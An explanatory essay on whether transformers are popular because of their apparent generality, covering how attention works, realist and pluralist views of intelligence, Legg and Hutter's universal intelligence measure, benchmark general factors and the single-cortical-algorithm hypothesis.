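# Whether transformers are popular because they are general, and the realist case for a single architecture in AI

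## The claim, and how a transformer works

The transformer is a design for neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Researchers at Google published it in 2017 for translating between languages. It now underlies nearly every large language model, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and engineers also use it for images, speech, protein structures and robots. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2026) connects the question of why one design spread so far with a dispute over what intelligence is.

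Their paper briefly discusses how researchers select models. Realists, who hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity by which one can measure any system, will favour unified architectures: general-purpose language models, "universal approximators" (families of functions that can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired), or designs that scale across many tasks. Pluralists, who hold that intelligence is many context-dependent capacities with no common measure, will favour a separate design for each cognitive domain, such as one model of how people infer each other's goals and another of how liars reason about what their listeners know. To emulate a whole brain, a pluralist would combine these specialised models efficiently. A rubric in the paper places modular systems between the two camps.

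The realist half of the passage ends with the sentence "The popularity of transformer architectures partly reflects their apparent domain-generality." Oldenburg and colleagues cite six works for the pluralist half but none for this sentence, and they move on to benchmarks without returning to it. It is a passing remark in a paper about something else, though many readers would probably agree with it.

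"Partly" is one of two words that soften the remark. It leaves room for other causes, and hardware is an obvious one. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) write in *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers, that researchers largely abandoned earlier architectures because those made poor use of graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once) and could not get through large datasets as quickly. "Partly" also makes the remark hard to refute, since it would be true even if generality had played a tiny role. The remark is worth testing only if it means that generality made a real difference to what people adopted.

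The word "apparent" leaves open whether the generality is real. Oldenburg and colleagues give a pluralist's reason for doubt: a language model may do well in many domains only because huge datasets contain enough statistical regularities for pattern matching across many kinds of text, not because it has domain-general reasoning. A mistaken impression of generality could have made transformers popular just as well as a correct one, because people choose based on what they believe.

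The passage therefore combines a claim about reasons, that realism favors a unified architecture, with a claim about causes, that generality made the transformer popular. The first is a matter of argument and would be open even if nobody had invented the transformer, while the second is a matter of history. Either can be true without the other. Even if realism does support a single design, laboratories may have switched to transformers only because they trained faster on the chips the laboratories already owned. If realism doesn't support a single design, a company might still have chosen transformers for their generality, because using one design for text, images and speech lets one team maintain one body of code, which a pluralist could like as much as anyone.

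### Architecture, weights and training

Serrano and colleagues explain the basic vocabulary with a spam filter that counts the rude words in an email and discards the email if the count passes a threshold. The decision to count rude words and compare the count with a threshold is the filter's architecture. They call the threshold, which is the filter's only adjustable number, a parameter. In a neural network, most parameters are called weights. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand.

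Training sets the weights using a loss function, a formula that gives a high number when the network's output is far from the right answer and a low one when it is close. Calculus shows which small change to each weight would lower the loss most steeply. The training program makes all those changes at once and repeats the procedure on fresh examples, a method called gradient descent. Serrano and colleagues compare it to a walker in the mountains at night who feels for the steepest way down and takes one careful step at a time.

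A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, so the right answers are already in the text. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next piece. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01.

The claim that transformers are popular because they are general is about an architecture, which is a plan of computation. Two transformers trained on different data share that plan but may have no skills in common.

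### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a transformer can process the unfinished sentence "When cats sleep they", a program cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter's *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes the usual practice, in which common words often have their own token, rarer ones are split into segments such as "pre" or "ing", and single characters stay in the vocabulary so that every word can be expressed. Gemma 4, a recent family of openly downloadable models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). This example assumes that each of the four words is one token. The network has a vector, a list of numbers set during training, for every entry in the vocabulary, and it replaces each token with its vector. In the original design, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*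 (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), each vector has 512 numbers.

A transformer needs separate information about word order. Its central operation, attention, gives the same result whatever order its inputs come in, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out. Phuong and Hutter note that without position information, the network would treat a text as a "bag of words", and "cats chase mice" would be no different from "mice chase cats". The original remedy is to add a second vector to each token's vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. They also tried learned position vectors, and the translations were about equally good.

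Now comes attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from the others. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of weights, which yields three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update "they", the layer compares the query of "they" with the key of each token by a dot product, meaning that it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The weights then determine how much of each token's value goes into the average. For the whole sequence at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

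softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a query or key.

Here is one such step with invented numbers. Let d be 2 and let the query of "they" be (2, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with (2, 1) | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.075 | (0, 1) |
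| cats | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.121 | 8.342 | 0.623 | (4, 0) |
| sleep | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.151 | (0, 2) |
| they | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.151 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 13.398, and each weight is an exponential divided by that sum. The first entry of the output is 0.623 × 4 + 0.151 × 1, or 2.64. The second is 0.075 × 1 + 0.151 × 2 + 0.151 × 1, or 0.53. So the new vector for "they" is (2.64, 0.53), and most of it comes from "cats", the noun that "they" refers to. These numbers are made up, but a similar pattern appears in real networks. Vaswani and colleagues plotted the attention weights for the word "its" in their translation model and found two places in the fifth layer where the weights were sharply concentrated and apparently helped work out what the pronoun stood for.

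Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. The original transformer used 64 entries, so without the division, typical scores would be around 8 in size. Softmax would then put almost all the weight on one token, and the gradients would be almost zero. Dividing by √64 brings the scores back to a size of about 1.

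A network that predicts the next token must not use later tokens during training, because the answer is among them. The attention layer therefore sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the example, "they" comes last and can draw on all four tokens, while "cats" can draw only on "When" and itself. The layer also runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. The 2017 model had eight heads. A version with a single full-size head scored 0.9 points lower than the best setting on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

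After attention has moved information between tokens, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. In the original model, it expands the vector's 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces every negative number with zero, and compresses the result back to 512. For both attention and the feed-forward network, the model adds the step's output to its input, then rescales the sum to keep the numbers in a manageable range. The 2017 decoder, the part that writes the translation, stacks six such layers, each with its own weights.

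After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector of "they" into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "dream" gets a probability of 0.2 and is the next token in the training text, the loss at this point is 1.61, and gradient descent adjusts every matrix in the network to reduce the loss. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Phuong and Hutter fit all of this, training included, into fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode.

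Engineers have changed the transformer's components since 2017 but kept its overall design. The original had a second stack, the encoder, to process the sentence being translated, and most language models now omit it. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 is one of these decoder-only transformers. It has a simpler rescaling step and a newer way of encoding position, and most of its layers restrict attention to a window of nearby tokens. One model in the family is a mixture of experts, which holds many alternative feed-forward networks but uses only a few for each token, so 3.8 billion of its 26 billion weights are active at a time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that larger commercial model as a mixture-of-experts transformer too.

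None of these steps depends on the tokens being words, which is largely why transformers seem general. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 cuts sound into 40-millisecond pieces, each a list of 640 numbers, and images into patches of 48 by 48 pixels. A lightweight projection turns each piece into the same kind of vector as a word's, and the same layers process all the vectors. The other models in the family still use separate vision encoders, and the two smallest also use an audio encoder that includes convolutional layers. A transformer can, by construction, take in any data that engineers can turn into vectors, but only experiments can show how well it learns from that data.

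### Three older designs

Every architecture has an inductive bias, a built-in preference among functions that fit the data equally well. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) compare the standard building blocks by which elements of the input can interact and where the network reuses the same rule.

The multilayer perceptron is the simplest of these architectures. In each layer, every input number connects to every output number, and each connection has its own weight. This design assumes almost nothing about how the parts of the input relate, so the network needs more examples to learn from. Battaglia and colleagues imagine training one to find the centre of mass of a set of planets. The order of the planets doesn't affect the answer, but nothing in the network's design reflects that. In the worst case it must learn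 each ordering separately, and eight planets have 40,320 orderings. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer is itself a small multilayer perceptron that processes each token separately.

A convolutional network slides a small filter over its input, applying the same weights at every position. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby elements matter most to each other and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions hold well for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and the statistics are similar across the image. Distant elements can affect each other only through a stack of layers. If a filter spans 10 positions and the sequence has 1,000, connecting the two ends takes roughly 100 layers, or about three if the filters in higher layers read positions spaced further and further apart.

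A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same rule at each step to combine the new item with a memory of fixed size. The leading version before 2017 was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Recurrent networks assume that order matters, that the same rule suits every step, and that the memory can hold whatever earlier information later steps need. The last assumption is hard to meet in long texts, where a name in the first sentence has to stay in memory through hundreds of updates before the network uses it again.

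Attention treats a sentence as a network in which every word is linked to every other, and Battaglia and colleagues classify it this way. Any token can affect any later one in a single step, and the same matrices are used at every position. The strength of each link depends on the input. In the worked example, the weight of 0.623 on "cats" came from the contents of the sentence, and the same matrices would produce other weights for another sentence. Unlike a convolutional network, a transformer with full attention starts with no preference for neighbouring tokens and must learn from data when neighbours matter. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a thousand tokens require a million scores in every head of every layer, although a model that predicts the next token discards nearly half of them.

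## Realism and pluralism about intelligence

An engineer can build a transformer without any view of what intelligence is, but a realist about intelligence has a reason to want one design for everything. The strength of that reason depends on what realism asserts, which Oldenburg and colleagues split into three claims. The ontological claim is that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system that has it, whether dolphin, human or machine. The epistemological claim is that science can discover this process. The methodological claim is that researchers can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three. They hold that many different processes make up intelligence, that researchers can understand each one only in the surroundings that shaped it, and that ranking different kinds of system against each other is impossible or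 meaningless.

"Realism" here combines two separate ideas, that intelligence is a real feature of the world and that it is one thing. The second is the one that matters for the choice between one architecture and many. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge the distinction in a footnote but keep the ideas together because, they say, AI researchers who hold one typically hold the other. But the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose theory of multiple intelligences they link to pluralism, could regard each of those intelligences as real. Someone else might use a single score for intelligence but consider it only a convenient summary, as an economist might with a price index.

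Oldenburg and colleagues first infer that a universal algorithm would rank every organism, then add a milder claim, that realism requires only that there be a best possible performance for any given amount of computing resources. A realist who accepts the milder claim can say that an ant performs about as well as anything could with the computing resources of an ant's brain.

### One score for every agent

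The most exact version of the realist picture is a formula from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In each round of their model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

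An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024.

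Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Nearly everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that try simple explanations first. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

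IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so chess counts for little in the score, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after which observations and acts at random a tenth of the time.

The weights can determine the result of such a comparison. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments: coin guessing, a maze and chess. On reference machine A, their shortest programs take 2, 3 and 5 bits. Machine B has the rules of chess built in but needs a longer program for coin guessing, so the lengths are 5, 3 and 2 bits. Real programs would be far longer, but only the differences in length affect the ranking.

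| Environment | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin guessing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Maze | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Chess | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1/32 | 1/4 |

With machine A, the learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/32, or 0.278, and the chess program scores 0.106. With machine B, the learner scores 0.125 and the chess program 0.281, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

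Switching reference machines changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so the three-bit difference between the machines on chess changes its weight by a factor of eight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine is simple.

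Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can bring the score of any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Their reference machine puts most of the weight on an environment that permanently cuts off all reward as soon as an agent acts differently from the chosen agent. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and a realist can insist that only natural ones count, but they found no satisfactory test of naturalness. One could require that a trusted machine be able to imitate the new one with a short program, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine.

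Any ranking of agents by intelligence needs either weights on environments or a set smaller than all computable environments, and people have to choose the weights or the set. A realist might try to avoid weights by calling one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards only one of them from then on, and another rewards only the other.

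Even with agreed weights, the formula would support only the claim about ranking, because it scores what an agent achieves, regardless of its internal processes. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but don't require any specific set of them. Two agents with no processes in common could get the same score, so a pluralist about mechanisms could accept the ranking.

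### AIXI, the agent with the top score

Oldenburg and colleagues' leading example of realist theory is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s. It has the highest universal intelligence by construction. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives the simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it. It then considers every way the future could unfold after each possible action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

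No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Confirming that a description is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program outputs. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones stop.

A program can still approximate some uncomputable quantities. It keeps improving a guess until the guess is as close as anyone could want, though nobody can tell when that has happened. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can approximate AIXI in its usual form, even in this way. One obstacle is that sometimes no finite amount of calculation can settle whether two actions have exactly equal value. Another is that the standard definition of value over an infinite future assumes the agent survives forever. A program can approximate AIXI if value is defined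 differently and the choice of action is allowed a small margin of error.

The score itself is just as hard to calculate. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs as test environments and weighting the results by program length, and Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make the measure practical in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. An ideal can be well defined even if it is unreachable, so these difficulties don't refute realism. But they do mean that every real agent is an approximation with limited resources, and which approximation works best depends on the environments it will encounter.

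### The desert ant and the octopus

Desert ants forage over featureless ground by path integration. As Oldenburg and colleagues describe it, the ant keeps track of how far and in which direction it has travelled and works out the way back from that. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from home in a straight line. In a forest full of obstacles this method would fail badly, and an animal would do better to rely on landmarks. Pluralists argue from this case that either there is no universal optimum, or the optimum depends on context and so isn't universal.

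Realists reply that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they implement the solution. They could add that the best strategy can depend on context while the standard of success stays fixed. For example, the best agent for a mixture of deserts and forests would use path integration in deserts and landmarks in forests, once it had observed which it was in.

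Pluralists reply that observers impose the description "path planning" and that the ant and the human face different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings. Oldenburg and colleagues express this view by saying that ants merely follow chemical gradients that happened to work in evolution, which contradicts their own account of path integration. An animal that integrates its path needs a record of where home is, which an animal following a scent may not need. This makes "finding the way home" look like a problem the ant really solves.

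The desert ant is still a problem for realists because comparing intelligence across environments requires deciding how much weight each environment gets. The ant gains nothing from skill in forests. Calling a more flexible agent more intelligent means giving forests some weight, and nothing about the ant or its life determines how much.

The octopus raises a different difficulty for the realist, because a significant part of its neural processing takes place in its arms, which work semi-autonomously. The pluralist argues that the realist must either deny that this processing is intelligence or accept that intelligence doesn't reduce to a central algorithm. The realist answers that the optimisation process matters, not where it physically runs. The pluralist objects that this answer assumes the point in dispute, that intelligence is separable from a particular body. Oldenburg and colleagues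 compare looking for the octopus's intelligence algorithm with looking for a "wetness algorithm" in water.

The octopus is the weaker of the two cases against realism. None of the three realist claims requires a central processor, and a web search that runs on hundreds of machines is still one computation. The octopus does show that someone has to decide where the agent ends. Legg and Hutter's formula scores whatever one treats as the agent, and a single arm would get a different score from the whole animal.

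### Whether pluralism empties the word

If intelligence is any cognitive strategy that lets an organism succeed in its surroundings, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest asking other questions, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is given its environment and features, and how innovative it is compared with others. They hold that such criteria apply only within a specific set of species. But judging which of two species is more innovative looks much like comparing their intelligence in one respect, which a strict pluralist says cannot be done.

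A pluralist can avoid the objection with a narrower definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. A tortoise's shell helps it survive without using any information, so the shell doesn't count as intelligence. An animal can also be better or worse at achieving each goal, so the definition allows differences of degree even if there is no common scale.

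### The general factor in benchmark scores

If intelligence is one capacity, systems that do well on one test should tend to do well on others, as people do. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on varied mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a common cause, which he called g. Researchers now run the same kind of analysis on language models, with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in place of mental tests. They look for the weighted sum of scores, or the hidden common factor, that best accounts for the differences between models. In people, this sum or factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation, as Krakauer reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

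In language models the share is often higher. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, cited in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), found that a general factor accounted for 65.6%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI used a more varied set of benchmarks, including video and computer-use tasks, and found that the first component accounted for only about half. Correlations between benchmarks depend surprisingly little on subject matter. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

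Part of this pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77% after he subtracted a steady trend over time. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, made a similar adjustment for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard, and the leading factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with an interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu also notes that the adjustment removes real progress along with any effect of the date. A large common factor remains in both analyses.

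Zhu tested whether one number captures everything the benchmarks have in common by predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other 11. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work or multi-step tool use, a simple average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better on average for the other eight benchmarks. The advantage was small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

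Other analyses also find structure that the common factor doesn't capture. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that one factor fits the leaderboard data, but with an extra link between a broad knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems, probably because the exam also contains science and mathematics questions. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) represents general ability and ability in each of 56 subjects as directions in space. The median angle between a subject's direction and the general one is about 6 degrees, but the largest is nearly 50, so the models' ranking in some subjects differs from their overall ranking.

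Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor is declining as laboratories specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those from the following six months. Each figure rests on seven models, and no second factor passed his statistical test. After subtracting the general component, he also finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as a sign that skills trade off against each other. The average is poor evidence for that, because when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as they do here, the subtraction alone produces an average of about −0.25.

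The correlations would look much the same without the single underlying capacity that a realist will infer from the common factor. For example, three laboratories might have budgets of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, and each might split its money equally between mathematics, coding and law. If scores rise with spending, the laboratory that is best at mathematics will also be best at coding and law, even if progress in one field never helps another. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, and contrasts it with a "deep" world in which a single ability drives all the scores. It sees a hint of the contingent world in a second, smaller component on which Anthropic's Claude models score high. These models are good at acting as agents and weaker at vision and mathematics, which fits what Anthropic has chosen to work on.

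Psychologists have had the same argument about g for a century. Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it. Several theories explain the pattern without such a capacity. In Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, each test draws on many small abilities, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. In mutualism, separate abilities help each other grow. In language models, the pattern could also arise because most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and their developers aim at the same known benchmarks. The benchmarks may also be too similar, which is how *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own 75% figure.

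Experiments could distinguish between these readings better than more correlations would. If training a model only on mathematics also improved its legal reasoning, that would favour the deep world. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general component predicts scores on an unusual task that is absent from every model's training data, though outsiders rarely know what that data contains. The analyses compare language models only with one another, so they cannot show that a language model, an ant and an octopus share a capacity. Nearly all the models are transformers, so the analyses also cannot show whether the architecture produces the general factor.

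### Views in between

A researcher can be a realist on one question and a pluralist on another. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that intelligence is one universal process but tests each domain separately because no universal test is currently feasible. Legg and Hutter's measure is uncomputable, which is a good reason to take this position. Oldenburg and colleagues also describe the reverse, someone who believes in many incommensurable kinds of intelligence but tries to break each one down into its component algorithms.

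Chilson and Schwitzgebel take another middle position. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and they accept that general intelligence exists as a matter of degree, so that a system is more generally intelligent if it succeeds across a broader range of goals and environments. But they reject summing these successes into a single score, because there are very many possible goals and environments and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

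Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that people don't expect of each other. An image classifier may do well on thousands of photographs and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. On a linear scale of intelligence, that mistake would put the system far below any human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead treat it as a blind spot, comparable to human optical illusions, and conclude that a single absurd error doesn't disprove general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test doesn't establish it either, because a correlation between puzzle-solving and wider ability in humans need not hold in machines.

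Their case against a single scale is stronger for some comparisons than for others. They say that a single number loses more information the more weakly abilities correlate. Among current language models, abilities correlate strongly on the usual benchmarks, so most reasonable weightings will rank a strong model above a weak one. The learner and the chess program in the worked example had opposite strengths, so their ranking depended entirely on the weights. The same is true of a language model and a desert ant.

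## The argument from realism to a single architecture

Even if intelligence is one universal capacity, it takes several more steps to conclude that engineers should build one design for every task. Oldenburg and colleagues don't spell these steps out. A complete argument could run as follows:

1. A single abstract process underlies all intelligence.
2. Systems that approximate this process will share a learning procedure.
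3. An architecture that embodies the procedure will do well across domains without domain-specific parts.
4. Therefore, unified architectures are the ones to build.

The first premise is the ontological claim in Oldenburg and colleagues' definition of realism. They also state a milder form of the conclusion, that realist assumptions "favor" unified architectures. The second and third premises are a reconstruction of what a realist would have to believe to get from the first premise to the conclusion. Some realists may like unified designs without having reasoned this way. The remark about what realist assumptions favor would still describe them accurately, but it would give nobody else a reason to build such a design.

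### One goal, many mechanisms

Whether the first premise supports the second depends on what "process" means. Oldenburg and colleagues compare intelligent systems to computers that run the same sorting algorithm with varying efficiency. But they also write that realists "do not assume identical algorithms" and hold only that all intelligent behaviour optimises the same abstract objective, such as maximising expected utility within computational limits. If all intelligent systems ran the same algorithm, they would almost certainly share a learning procedure, but it is hard to believe that a person, an octopus and a chess program run the same algorithm. A shared objective is more plausible, but different systems could pursue it in different ways.

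The vision scientist David Marr separated these questions in 1982. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) summarises his view that an information-processing system has to be explained at three levels: the task it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that runs them. Sorting, for example, is one task that several algorithms can solve. Insertion sort takes names one at a time and moves each back to its place among the earlier ones. For 1,000 names in random order it makes about 250,000 comparisons, while merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, makes fewer than 10,000. If only a few neighbouring names are out of order, insertion sort needs little more than 1,000 comparisons and merge sort still needs about 5,000. Both methods always sort correctly, and which one is better depends on the lists one expects to get.

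Resource-rational analysis, an approach in psychology, applies the same idea to minds by treating thinking as the best use of limited time, memory and energy. Suppose a success earns 100 points and each second of thought subtracts 10. A quick rule that works 80% of the time and takes a tenth of a second scores 79 on average. Careful planning that works 95% of the time but takes five seconds scores 45. If each second subtracts only 0.1 points, planning scores 94.5 and the quick rule about 80. The best mechanism depends on the penalty for time, even though the objective stays the same. An agent that has to dodge predators and store food for the winter should have both mechanisms and a way of choosing between them.

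A realist could therefore build a modular system for purely realist reasons. *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) describes a brain model called SPAUN that comes close to this. It recognises images with a hierarchy of feature detectors, holds items in memory with a recurrent network, and has other parts for choosing actions and manipulating symbols. One mathematical framework describes all these parts, yet they have different structures and do different jobs.

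The second premise also concerns a learning procedure rather than an architecture. Gradient descent trains convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, so even if it turned out to be the universal procedure, engineers could still use a different architecture for each kind of data. And some systems achieve goals with hardly any learning, as Deep Blue did by searching through possible chess moves.

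Similar behaviour also does not show that two systems share a procedure. When people's answers fit the rules of logic or probability, this does not prove that they apply such rules to symbols in their heads. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that neural networks now behave in similar ways, which undermines much of the evidence that people use symbols like this. The paper also notes that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems produced, including language, code and mathematics.

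A realist can fall back on a weaker premise. Fixed strategies fail when an agent faces enough different environments, so any broadly capable agent has to learn, and there may be only a few efficient ways to learn. We can't confirm this from AIXI, because every real approximation of it takes its own shortcuts. The weaker premise is a guess about what exists in nature and engineering, and the brain is the obvious place to check it.

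### The single-cortical-algorithm hypothesis

The third premise needs some limits before anyone can test it. No-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem, so the premise can only be about domains that matter in practice. It also has to be about learning from a realistic amount of data, which the universal approximators on Oldenburg and colleagues' list don't guarantee. An existing general learner would then be good evidence for the premise, and some neuroscientists and AI researchers believe the human neocortex is one.

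The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that its local circuits work in a way that is "qualitatively similar in all neocortical regions" (quoted on Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* page). He added that there was nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex or sensory about the sensory cortex. On this view, regions do different things because they have different inputs and outputs.

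Mountcastle's main evidence was anatomical and electrical. In *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex* (1988), he describes electrode recordings from the part of the cortex that handles touch. An electrode that goes straight down meets neurons with similar responses in every layer, while one that moves sideways passes through blocks 200 to 500 micrometres wide, with abrupt changes between them. Mountcastle took these vertical columns to be repeated units. But he conceded that nobody could define precisely what operation any small area of the neocortex performs, and he listed whether operations differ between areas as an open question. *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model*, part of a research programme built on his idea, acknowledges that he never proposed an algorithm. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) calls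 the idea extremely attractive but concludes that no theory yet clearly explains the full range of cortical functions.

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from ferrets whose eyes were connected to the hearing part of the brain. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes an operation on newborn ferrets that removed the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals to the cortex. The researchers left the connections between the thalamus and the cortex alone, so any visual organisation in the auditory cortex had to develop in response to the new signals.

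In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer the same angle sit together in patches. Sharma and colleagues found the same arrangement in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. The neurons were as selective about angle as those in the visual cortex of three normal ferrets, but the map was less orderly. It had larger patches and fewer "pinwheels", the points around which all the preferred angles meet, with 1.1 per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The long-range connections within the rewired area were partway between the normal auditory and visual patterns.

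Another experiment tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. Researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left for a light shown to the normal side and right for a sound. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that, in control tests, destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made no significant difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex, however, left the ferrets largely unable to detect the light, although they could still detect sounds.

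Makin and Krakauer don't think the auditory cortex took on a new function. They argue that detecting a light may need only a generic operation that the area already performs on sound, and that the behavioural test didn't show that the animals used the area's new preferences for angles. This goes a little too far, because the ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish gratings of different fineness, though less sharply than with normal vision. A generic operation is also partly what the hypothesis predicts. The original experimenters suggested that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality", and Makin and Krakauer quote them with approval. They disagree about whether an area can change what it computes, but the realist case requires only that sight and hearing use much the same computation from the start.

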